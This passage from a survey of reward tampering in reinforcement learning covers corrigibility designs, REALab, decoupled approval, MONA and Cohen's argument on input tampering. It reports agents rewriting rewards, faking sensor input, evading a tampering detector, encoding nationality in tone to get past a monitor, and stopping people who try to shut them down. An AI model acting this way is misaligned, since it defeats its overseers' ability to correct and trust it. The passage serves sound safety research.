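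Everitt and Hutter's alternative is an agent that ignores the effect of such changes and plans as if it will follow today's reward function at every later step. In the example, it expects six diamonds if it leaves the owner alone and five if it spends a step on blocking, so it does not interfere. It actually collects three. The path is missing from the diagram of the agent's beliefs but still exists in the diagram of what really happens.

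Q-learning values an action as if the best actions for the current goal will follow, so it may already ignore future changes to that goal. SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, so it may learn that a changed goal leads to different behaviour. Designers who want an agent that ignores such changes need to check that it does not learn to predict them.

Because its forecast is mistaken, the agent may carry rocks to the goal area one day and remove them the next, after the rule changes. For the same reason, it has no incentive to repair a broken communication line to its owner, or to avoid actions the owner will later want to reverse. Everitt and Hutter call an agent weakly corrigible if it only tolerates correction, and strongly corrigible if it also preserves people's ability to correct it and avoids changes that would be hard to undo.

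They imagine an agent that can start a diamond-making process that nobody can easily stop. The agent can predict that its user wants only a million diamonds and will change the reward function once those exist. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function rewards every diamond. The agent doesn't resist when the user later changes its goal, but by then neither of them can easily stop the process.

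The analysis assumes that the reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If another party could read the function and offered good terms only to agents with certain goals, the agent would again have a reason to rewrite it. This could happen between programs that inspect each other's code before making a deal.

### Rewarding the belief instead of the picture

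Input tampering takes a different path, in which the action changes the condition of the sensor and so changes the observation and the reward. Everitt and Hutter illustrate it with another version of rocks and diamonds, in which the agent sees only four nearby tiles. By visiting a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture stuck to part of a camera lens. The fakes move with the agent, so it earns the most observed reward by filling its view with them and walking to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear.

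One remedy bases the reward on the agent's complete history of observations and actions. If some fixed plan reliably completes the task, the designers can reward the agent only while it follows that plan. In one layout, the plan is to step up, step right and stop. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but designers who already know the plan could program the agent to follow it. The reward function also cannot penalize an agent that has already replaced it.

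A more practical remedy, following Hibbard's proposal, is to reward the agent according to its beliefs about the world. An agent that plans with a predictive model keeps a belief state, which summarises what it has learned that helps predict future observations. The reward function takes this belief state as input instead of the latest observation. In the diagram, the observation affects the reward only by informing the belief, so the agent gains no reward by putting tape over the lens.

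The designers now have to protect the predictive model. Suppose its belief state lists the probability that the floor is clean, followed by the probability that it is dirty. A robot that is 90% sure the floor is clean has the belief state (0.9, 0.1). If retraining reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that reads the first number returns 0.1 instead of 0.9. An agent that foresees this may resist improvements to its model. Making the agent ignore future changes to the model removes this motive, provided that the model is private and the reward function stays fixed.

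The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent could earn reward by reaching belief states that the function misinterprets. The beliefs must cover the task too, but a model trained to predict observations need not track the real diamonds unless future observations might reveal them. The gridworld meets this condition because the agent's view starts out clear and can become clear again. If the fake diamonds were permanent and filled the agent's view, the real ones would no longer affect what it saw, and its model could stop tracking them. Demski regards this as the hard version of the delusion box problem, since nobody can give an agent a perfect model of the real world.

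### Learning from people the agent can influence

When people's feedback shapes the reward function, the agent's actions can also affect its reward by influencing the person and, through them, the feedback. Current-RF optimisation closes this route too if the agent ignores future changes to its reward function. The agent then gains nothing by influencing feedback that will affect only later versions of the function, but for the same reason it has no motive to ask for feedback.

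Direct learning gives it a motive. This is a form of value learning, so the agent's target is the intended reward function, which none of its actions can change. Its update takes the form

P(intended function | feedback, actions) ∝ P(intended function) × P(feedback | intended function, actions).

The last term includes the agent's actions, so the agent can account for anything it did to obtain the answer. Suppose a robot thinks a heap of newspapers is equally likely to be trash or keepsakes. Throwing out trash is worth 1, throwing out keepsakes −1, and leaving the heap 0. If the robot asks a neutral question, the owner says "trash" 90% of the time when the newspapers are trash and 10% of the time when they are keepsakes. If it asks a leading question, the figures are 95% and 85%.

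| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value if the robot takes "trash" at face value | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected value if the robot allows for how it asked | 0.4 | 0.05 |

A robot that believes whatever the owner says prefers the leading question, because it is more likely to hear "trash". The direct learner prefers the neutral question, because it learns more from the answer. The figures in the second row also show what the robot would achieve on average by acting on the owner's answer.

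Direct learning depends on an accurate model of how people's answers relate to what they want, including how the agent's behaviour influences them. A direct learner has to work out what it would learn under each plan before scoring that plan. Programmers may instead infer the best reward function from past feedback and use it to judge every future plan, but this produces the agent that ignores future changes.

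In a third remedy, the designers choose a safe policy, and the agent uses the reward function that people's feedback would have produced if it had followed that policy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If its instructions instead refer to the reward that someone would have written had nobody turned the agent on, it learns nothing about that reward by forging a message.

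To use this method, an agent has to infer what would have happened if it had followed a safe policy instead. The designers also need a safe policy that would have led to useful feedback. If the policy were to stay in a cupboard, for example, the owner would have had little reason to comment on the robot's cleaning.

### When an agent can choose what it will learn

Armstrong and colleagues also provide a test for whether an agent can steer its own learning. They describe a learning process by P(R | h), the probability it gives to reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. A process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come only from what the agent has learned about its environment:

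P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Here μ is a possible environment. The environment determines the right reward function, or at least the probability that each reward function is right, and the agent's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in.

The weaker property is unriggability. The agent averages the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities, and a process is unriggable if, at every stage, the expected value of this average is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. This condition resembles the conservation of expected ethics that Armstrong proposed in 2015. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be influenceable.

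In one example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. Banking earns a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and medicine earns only 1 under the doctor reward function. Whether the child can steer the answer depends on what the parents would say.

If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child expects a 50% chance of "banker" whichever parent it asks. The process is still influenceable, because in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the choice of parent decides the career. If the child knows that the parents will give these answers, the process is riggable, because the child can ensure the answer is "banker" by asking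 the mother.

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother subtracts 1 from the reward under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then scores 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father and becoming a doctor scores only 1. Yet asking the father would have been better under each function taken alone, scoring 10 instead of 9 for banking and 1 instead of 0 for medicine.

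Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the best policy to do so. Relabelling replaces the functions the agent might learn and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged. A riggable process may therefore cause no such sacrifice with its current reward functions, but it would with some others.

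Another theorem gives a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every complete history, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. In the example with independent parents, the construction assigns 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function to the world where both parents say "banker", and an equal mixture of the two functions to each world where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the two remaining worlds are equally likely, and their functions average to the banker function.

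Despite this equivalence, an unriggable process can still give an agent a reason to tamper with its reward. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide both its colour and which colour it should want to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward without changing the side it will play. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and tries to lose. By the theorem, some uninfluenceable process would lead to the same behaviour. Designers therefore still have to choose the right facts for the reward function to depend on. The constraint in value reinforcement learning had a similar gap, because it sometimes permitted a reversed rating.

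### Asking the nearer parent

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a grid of twelve squares. Money lay just north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope just south. The father was one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. A standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, and gave each career equal weight if it asked neither. A counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would have given if it had gone straight to her. Both agents used Q-learning, over 1,000 runs for each set-up.

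| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Value by its own estimate | Its true reward | True reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
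| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because the banker function becomes official only when the agent hears that answer. In the second, it avoids both parents. It can predict that they would say "doctor", but until one of them does, money still counts for half its full value. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

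The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers defined the mother's answer as correct and based that agent's learning rule on it. The experiment shows what behaviour each learning rule encourages, but not how designers should decide whose answer to treat as correct.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To make it uninfluenceable, designers must define a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent or as asking. That is hard to reconcile with correcting mistakes as they appear. Everitt and Hutter suggest a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that people will change that process. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace it with a rule that keeps the present reward function, and the agent has no motive to stop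 them.

### Comparing the designs

Most of these remedies use one of two methods. Some judge the future by the present version of something the agent could change, such as its reward function or predictive model, and must then deal with an agent whose goals change over time. Others make the reward depend on a hidden quantity the agent can't reach, which is harder to specify and takes more computation. In the published version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter, joined by Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, note that many of the designs can be combined. None of the designs ensures that the intended reward function is a good one, so a robot whose reward function ignores the corridor could still sweep trash into it. Decoupled approval, a design from 2020, instead collects feedback on actions the agent has not taken.

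In the table, "closed" means that the agent gains nothing by tampering through a route if the stated conditions hold. Accidents and tampering by others remain possible.

| Design | Rewriting the reward function | Feeding it false input | Influencing feedback | Main conditions and costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward signal | Open | Open | Open | None |
| Running total, with payment for each rise | Open | Open | Open | Brief faults correct themselves |
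| Today's reward function, foreseeing changes | Closed, but the agent may block corrections | Open | Open, since the agent may prevent feedback | Needs query access |
| Today's reward function, ignoring changes | Closed | Open | Closed | Reward function must be private; no motive to seek or preserve correction |
| Reward based on the full history | Open | Closed | Open | A fixed plan must reliably do the task; hard to write |
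| Reward based on beliefs | Open | Closed | Open | Beliefs must track the task, and the reward function must read them correctly |
| Direct learning of the intended function | Closed | Open unless rewards depend on beliefs | Closed | Needs an accurate model of how feedback relates to what people want |
| Feedback that a safe policy would have produced | Closed | Open unless rewards depend on beliefs | Closed | Needs a suitable safe policy and an accurate causal model |
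| Today's reward function applied to beliefs, ignoring changes to both | Closed | Closed | Closed | Combines the conditions of both designs; still only weakly corrigible |

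## Feedback on actions the agent did not take, 2020 to 2025

A causal diagram analysis starts from what an agent maximises, but a neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no written goal to inspect. Its training algorithm makes an action more likely when high feedback follows it. In 2020, DeepMind researchers built a simulated world to measure which behaviour the algorithm strengthens when the agent can interfere with its feedback.

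### A world that contains its own reward channel

In most simulated environments, the simulator computes the reward and passes it to the learning algorithm through a channel outside the simulated world, so the agent's actions in that world cannot affect the channel. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption. Their platform, *REALab*, removes it by delivering feedback only through registers, which are objects in the simulated room that the agent can push, carry or throw.

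The usual register consists of a base block and an offset block, and its value is the difference between their positions along one axis. A program called the feedback provider reports a number by placing the offset block that distance from the base block's original position. Suppose the base block starts at 0 and the provider reports a reward of 1 by placing the offset block at 1. If the agent drags the offset block to 50, the register reads 50 until the next report. If it drags the base block to −50, the register reads 51, and it will still read 50 too high after every later report.

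In one standard REALab setup, one register holds the agent's score so far, and the provider writes each change in the score to a second register, which the agent reads as its reward. The agent can tamper with either register. A lasting increase in the score register raises the reward only once, because the provider reports changes, whereas a lasting increase in the reward register raises it at every step.

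Tampering in REALab arises from the simulated physics, so the designers don't have to list the ways to do it. But the registers hold only one number each, the agent cannot alter its own code, and it can complete the tasks without noticing the registers. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the registers and the objects the agent needed, because an agent that rarely came near the registers never discovered tampering. They treat the platform as a unit test. A design that tampers in REALab is a poor candidate for real use, but one that passes may still tamper in a world with more ways to do so.

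### Rating one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) replaces the reward with approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. The agent then only has to learn which action has the highest approval in each state, so the designers can set the discount factor γ to 0. This removes the incentive to prepare for tampering several steps ahead, but the agent still has an incentive to take an action that immediately raises its own rating.

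The agent could describe each action and wait for a rating before acting, so that the action could not affect its own rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical, because a person would have to respond at every step. Their method, decoupled approval, has a similar effect without the wait. In each state s:

1. The agent draws an action a from its policy π.
2. It draws another action k, the query, from the same policy, independently of a.
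3. It carries out a, which leads to a new state s′.
4. The supervisor gives the query a true rating, δ(s, k).
5. The agent receives δ(s, k) + c(s′), where c(s′) is whatever the feedback channel adds in the new state.
6. The training algorithm uses this number to make k more or less likely in state s.

In the version based on policy gradients, a common way to train neural networks, the last step is

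θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s).

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the step size, d̃ is the rating received, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make k more likely. The corruption contributes E[c(s′) ∇ log π(k | s)] to the average update. In a given state, s′ depends on the action taken and not on the query, so this average splits into a product:

E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

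The second factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are:

Σ_k π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ_k π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

Therefore, corruption of any size does not, on average, push the policy in any direction. In ordinary training, the agent receives a rating of the action it took, so k and a are the same. The average then no longer splits, and the algorithm credits the action with the corruption it caused.

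Suppose a cleaning robot can clean, which its owner rates 1, or press a button, which the owner rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating the robot receives at that step. These numbers match a small test by Uesato and colleagues. If the robot chooses each action half the time, the four combinations below are equally likely. The last column shows the rating multiplied by +0.5 for a query about pressing and by −0.5 for a query about cleaning. These factors are the gradients when θ is the log-odds of pressing.

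| Action taken | Action rated | Rating received | Push towards the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | −0.5 |
| Clean | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Clean | 11 | −5.5 |
| Press | Press | 10 | +5 |

The average update is −0.25, the same as if the button did nothing. Ordinary training uses only the rows where the two actions match, which average +2.25, so the robot learns to press the button. Individual updates in the decoupled version are still large, however, so strong corruption makes learning noisier.

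### A correction for Q-learning

Uesato and colleagues also adapt Q-learning, where Q(s, k) now estimates the approval for action k in state s. Drawing the query independently is not enough here, because the changing policy influences both the action and the query. The two draws are independent at each step but correlated over the whole of training. While pressing the button has the higher estimate, the robot presses it more often and also asks about pressing more often. The estimate for pressing is therefore based mostly on inflated ratings, and the estimate for cleaning mostly on accurate ones.

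The remedy is to divide the step size by the probability of the query:

α = α₀ / (M(s) π_K(k | s)),

where α₀ is a constant, M(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and π_K is the policy that chooses queries. An action that the robot rarely asks about then gets a larger update whenever it does come up, which balances the estimates.

In the two-action test, the researchers ran each method 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, decoupled Q-learning preferred the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. Without the correction, it reached that level in only 15 runs, and ordinary Q-learning on approval never did. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in 95 runs and the ordinary policy gradient in none.

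Uesato and colleagues prove that the average policy-gradient update in any state equals the update that true approval would have produced. For the corrected Q-learning, they prove that the difference between the estimates of any two actions converges to the true difference in approval, so the estimates may all be too high but will rank the actions correctly. The Q-learning proof assumes a separate estimate for every state and action, and the researchers cannot guarantee that a large neural network trained by policy gradients will reach the best policy. Both results also assume that the channel adds the same amount to a rating whichever action the query names. The agent will do well at the task only if the supervisor's approval is also accurate.

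### Apples and registers

The main experiment took place in a REALab room with small apples worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode. A neural network trained beforehand on the true reward served as the supervisor and did not penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the register was ever wrong by more than 10.

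| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward through registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, corrected | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
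| True reward from outside the world | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with an ordinary reward moved the registers and ignored the apples. The approval agents without decoupling mostly collected apples, but tampered when they passed close to a register. The agent trained with the decoupled policy gradient tampered no more often than the agent in the last row, which had nothing to gain from the registers and presumably disturbed them by accident.

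Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from approval and the short horizon rather than decoupling. The approval agents also had a supervisor that already knew how to do the task. In another REALab task, where the supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering, the policy-gradient agents tampered in only 1% of episodes with or without decoupling. The benefit of decoupling was clearer in 1,000 small random worlds where the corruptions were larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy gradient achieved at least 80% of the supervisor's return in every world, while the ordinary version did so in 35% of them.

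The tampering detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but it failed when the researchers trained a new agent against it. They used it to penalise the new agent and to end the episode when the detector's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one slightly at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

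### When the corruption favours one answer

The proofs do not cover what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings of queries about themselves. Suppose pressing the button now adds 10 only to ratings of pressing, by briefly persuading the owner that pressing is excellent. If the robot presses with probability p, a query about pressing receives an average rating of 10p, and a query about cleaning receives 1. Decoupled training then favours the button once p exceeds 10%.

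In this example, the outcome of decoupled training depends on how often the robot presses the button before training starts. If it does so less than 10% of the time, decoupled training still favours cleaning, whereas ordinary training favours the button regardless of how often the robot pressed it before. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantees could extend to agents that rarely choose such actions, but they leave the proof to later work.

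The 10% threshold no longer applies if the owner stays persuaded. Every later query about pressing then receives 10, whatever the robot is doing at the time, so one accidental press could be enough to teach the robot to press. Decoupling gives the robot no credit for persuading the owner, but the robot keeps learning from the owner it has changed. Both REALab and decoupled approval use a personal assistant that changes its user's preferences as a motivating example. The proofs apply if the user merely becomes more generous with every rating, but not if the user comes to prefer particular things that are easy to provide.

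How long a corruption lasts matters less if it affects all ratings equally. Permanently moving a base block adds the same number to every later rating, so the number cancels out. But if the agent permanently jams the register at one value, later ratings carry no information about the owner's preferences.

The supervisor also has to judge an action that nobody has carried out. An owner can easily predict what will happen if a robot picks up a newspaper, but may have no idea what would result from an unfamiliar business plan. The experiments, which ran for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate, avoided this difficulty by using a trained network as the supervisor. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking people about larger actions, such as moving to a particular place, instead of individual motor commands. Larger actions are easier to judge, but a single one may set off a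 long sequence of steps that includes tampering.

### Training on a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also rely on a supervisor's forecasts, but for a different purpose. Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved return through at least two steps that would not be enough separately. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of the whole return, a MONA agent learns to maximise only

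r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. If an early step makes a later evaluation easier to cheat, the later reward gives that step no credit.

Unlike decoupled approval, MONA uses ratings of the action the agent takes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the current rating, for example by convincing a person that the action will turn out well. The approval agents that tampered with nearby registers in REALab had the same incentive.

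Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In a programming task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but very simple tests that its programs could easily pass. Its observed reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA agent had a lower observed reward but wrote better programs.

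In another task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant based on its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply but the MONA agent's did not. In one run they rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake, and the ordinary agent still hid it, probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

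The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should earn about 1. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both and earn about 2. Blocking the camera increases the agent's total reward as long as it adds fewer than 100 steps.

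The overseer's estimates in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that did the task without tampering. An agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the estimates, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera, but designers would have to find it.

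A fourth environment gave no useful comparison. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but settled on honest bidding under both methods.

### How much the overseer may see

MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen model make the decision from the agent's summary, then using the reward for that decision as the approval. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, and it does stop the agent from coordinating its summaries with its own later decisions. But the agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and the reward hacking returned.

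Stronger forecasters can cause a similar problem. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Farquhar and colleagues expect that in many cases the best compromise is for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be without watching what the agent does next.

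Under MONA, the agent cannot learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues doubt, for example, that MONA could have produced AlphaGo's surprising 37th move. They prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's estimates are those of the best policy, and that estimates based on an expert's policy produce an agent at least as good as the expert. Both results concern the reward as the designers specified it. Neither result proves that MONA always prevents multi-step hacking, since an agent may happen to take a step that prepares for a hack because the step looks good for other reasons. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of current systems to improve monitoring before resorting to MONA.

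In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) re-examined the results that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents in that environment. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm what the released data contain but do not come from a new training run.

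Heath also replaced the exact approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, a second estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking, and the difference between the two was the approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath notes that an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so with longer training it could learn either to do the task properly or to block the camera.

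## Whether an agent can learn what the signal stands for, 2019 to 2026

Decoupled approval and MONA change how a training algorithm assigns credit, but they do not determine what the trained agent aims for. Many earlier designs, from Omohundro's chess machine to direct learning of the intended reward function, simply give the agent the right aim. But people who train an agent have only examples and rewards, and the agent could learn from these to pursue either the true reward or the observed reward.

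### Two lessons from one box

Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a box on the wall. The box takes in pictures of the room and puts out a voltage, which is the reward. Let f be the function the designers built into the box, Bₜ the function the box actually computes at time t, and oₜ the picture it receives. The robot could learn to maximise either of two sums:

Σ f(oₜ) or Σ Bₜ(oₜ).

Nobody touches the box during training, so Bₜ equals f at every step and the sums are identical. They differ only once the robot can open the box. A robot that learned the first sum gains nothing by rewiring the box, because f(oₜ) stays the same whatever the box does, but one that learned the second has an incentive to rewire it.

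The right lesson depends on what the designers wanted. If they had built the box to power a lamp, they would want a high voltage, and f would only describe how the box is currently wired. The pictures and voltages in the training data fit both purposes.

The designers could write f into the robot, which would make the box unnecessary. They could also have the robot treat its training rewards as evidence about f. Such a robot might take the box apart to see how it works, but it would have to interpret the parts as the designers do. For example, it would have to decide what a split in a wire means for the function the box is supposed to compute.

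Another remedy is to show the robot cases in which the two sums differ. The designers could unplug the box for an afternoon and enter the rewards by hand, so that f still predicts the rewards but the voltage doesn't. Expecting some noise in its rewards would also make the robot less likely to mistake a quirk of the hardware for part of its goal.

Like current-RF optimisation, these remedies do not protect the input, so a robot whose objective depends only on f(oₜ) can still tape over the lens. The same ambiguity now arises in the observations, because "there is no trash in the room" and "there is no trash in the picture" both fit all the training data.

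The designers can move the boundary further out by teaching the robot what counts as trash, a floor or a person, and requiring it to express its goal in those terms. A photograph of a clean floor held in front of the lens would then count as a photograph, not as a clean floor. People are fairly reliable judges of such features. They are less likely to be confused when asked whether a crumpled receipt is trash, or whether a blurred picture shows the floor, than when asked what they ultimately value, so the robot can ask them many such questions. But the examples will never cover every case, and a more capable robot in a more complicated world will find more of the gaps.

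### The magic box and the camera

A more general argument suggests that further examples cannot fully teach an agent what its reward stands for. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. If people send it a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. Cohen et al. add that "no observation can refute that", since anything the agent learns about its goal also reaches it as a message.

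Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. This assumes away the problem of choosing the right measure. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways:

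- The distal model holds that the reward equals the number on the box.
- The proximal model holds that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

Nothing has ever come between the camera and the box, so the models fit the past equally well. Their relative odds therefore stay where the agent first set them, as with the mirror worlds in the no-free-lunch theorem.

The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the sheet has a 1 on it. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives a reward of 1, so it rejects the distal model. This result was almost certain because the reward reaches the agent through the camera.

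One of the podcast's hosts asks whether the designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that they would need some signal, such as a button. The proximal model could then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which would fit the data again. He concedes that the distal model doesn't need this exception. If the designers could make the proximal model complicated enough, the agent might never take it seriously. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether that could work.

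The same reply applies when the designers unplug the reward box. The robot can conclude that what matters is the reward it receives, whether that comes through the wire or by hand.

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* extends the argument to other kinds of feedback, such as human ratings of courses of action the agent never took. The raters see only a record of actions and observations, and have to judge how good the world would be at the end of it. In one such record, the actions might secretly start other programs that serve the agent while the observations look normal, and raters could not be expected to give it a low rating. The agent would therefore learn to value whatever looks good to someone who has seen only the record, and would have a reason to arrange for good-looking observations.

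If people instead rate how promising each action is, as in decoupled approval, Cohen expects the agent to behave roughly like a machine that imitates a careful person. He thinks such an agent would be no more capable or safe than the imitator. The experiments don't support so harsh a view of approval, at least for current systems, since the approval agents in REALab tampered much less than the agents with an ordinary reward.

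Cohen also disputes part of the analysis behind current-RF optimisation. He calls reward function tampering a phantom problem for an agent that plans with a model of the world and already has its reward function. Such an agent does not need to model the function as something it could change, so it will not plan to change it. He considers input tampering the real danger. He argues that the proposed remedy, basing reward on the agent's beliefs, is unworkable in general because designers would have to give the agent a perfect model of the world.

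### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions about advanced agents. The table combines the reasons and exceptions that Cohen gives in the essay and the interview.

| Assumption | Reason for it | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does | It could hardly outperform a human therapist otherwise | An agent that earns reward without asking where it comes from |
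| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts on them rationally | Competent action includes deciding what is worth finding out | A pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst plausible model, or a quantiliser |
| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model | An agent that works in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway | A chess program that has only ever known the board |
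| 4. Tests that separate the two models are possible and cheap | A brilliant agent can usually think of a cheap test | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards, or one that has stopped learning |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it | Many actions offer many routes to the reward channel | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the episode ends |
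| 6. It can probably beat a weaker agent at any game that can be won | This is much of what "advanced" means | An agent no more capable than the people guarding the channel |

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test and adopts the proximal model. The other two imply that this ends in disaster. An agent that wants the camera to see a 1 for the next million years gains a little from every extra precaution. If it can reduce the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it will, because it has no other goal. Those precautions take energy and other resources that people need, for example to grow food.

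One host suggests that the agent would find it easier to overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen answers that people would notice and shut the agent down, so it would still have to stop them to keep its reward.

This second half of the argument requires stronger assumptions. A robot that tapes over a lens for an afternoon satisfies the first four assumptions and is wireheading, but it does not threaten the food supply. The disaster requires an agent that plans over a long horizon and can defeat everyone who tries to stop it. Cohen accepts this and makes no claim about agents at roughly human level.

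In his essay, Cohen considers very advanced agents built by people who ignore his argument. He gives at most a 10% chance that every one of them would happen to break at least one of the assumptions. His figures are his own estimates, not measurements, and he describes them as deliberately optimistic.

### What a 10% doubt is worth

The proximal model's influence on an agent depends on how likely the agent thinks the model is to be correct and how much it would lose by tampering if the model were wrong. The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from a published source.

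Suppose honest work scores 0.9 per step, whether the agent's goal concerns the world or the number delivered. Tampering scores 1.0 if the number is what counts. If the world is what counts, tampering costs c, so the agent scores 0.9 − c. An agent that gives the number a credence of 10% expects tampering to score

0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × (0.9 − c) = 0.91 − 0.9c.

This is more than 0.9 if c is below about 0.011. In general, if the credence is p and honest work scores h, tampering pays when

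c < p(1 − h) / (1 − p).

With h still at 0.9, the threshold is about 0.001 for a credence of 1% and 0.1 for a credence of 50%.

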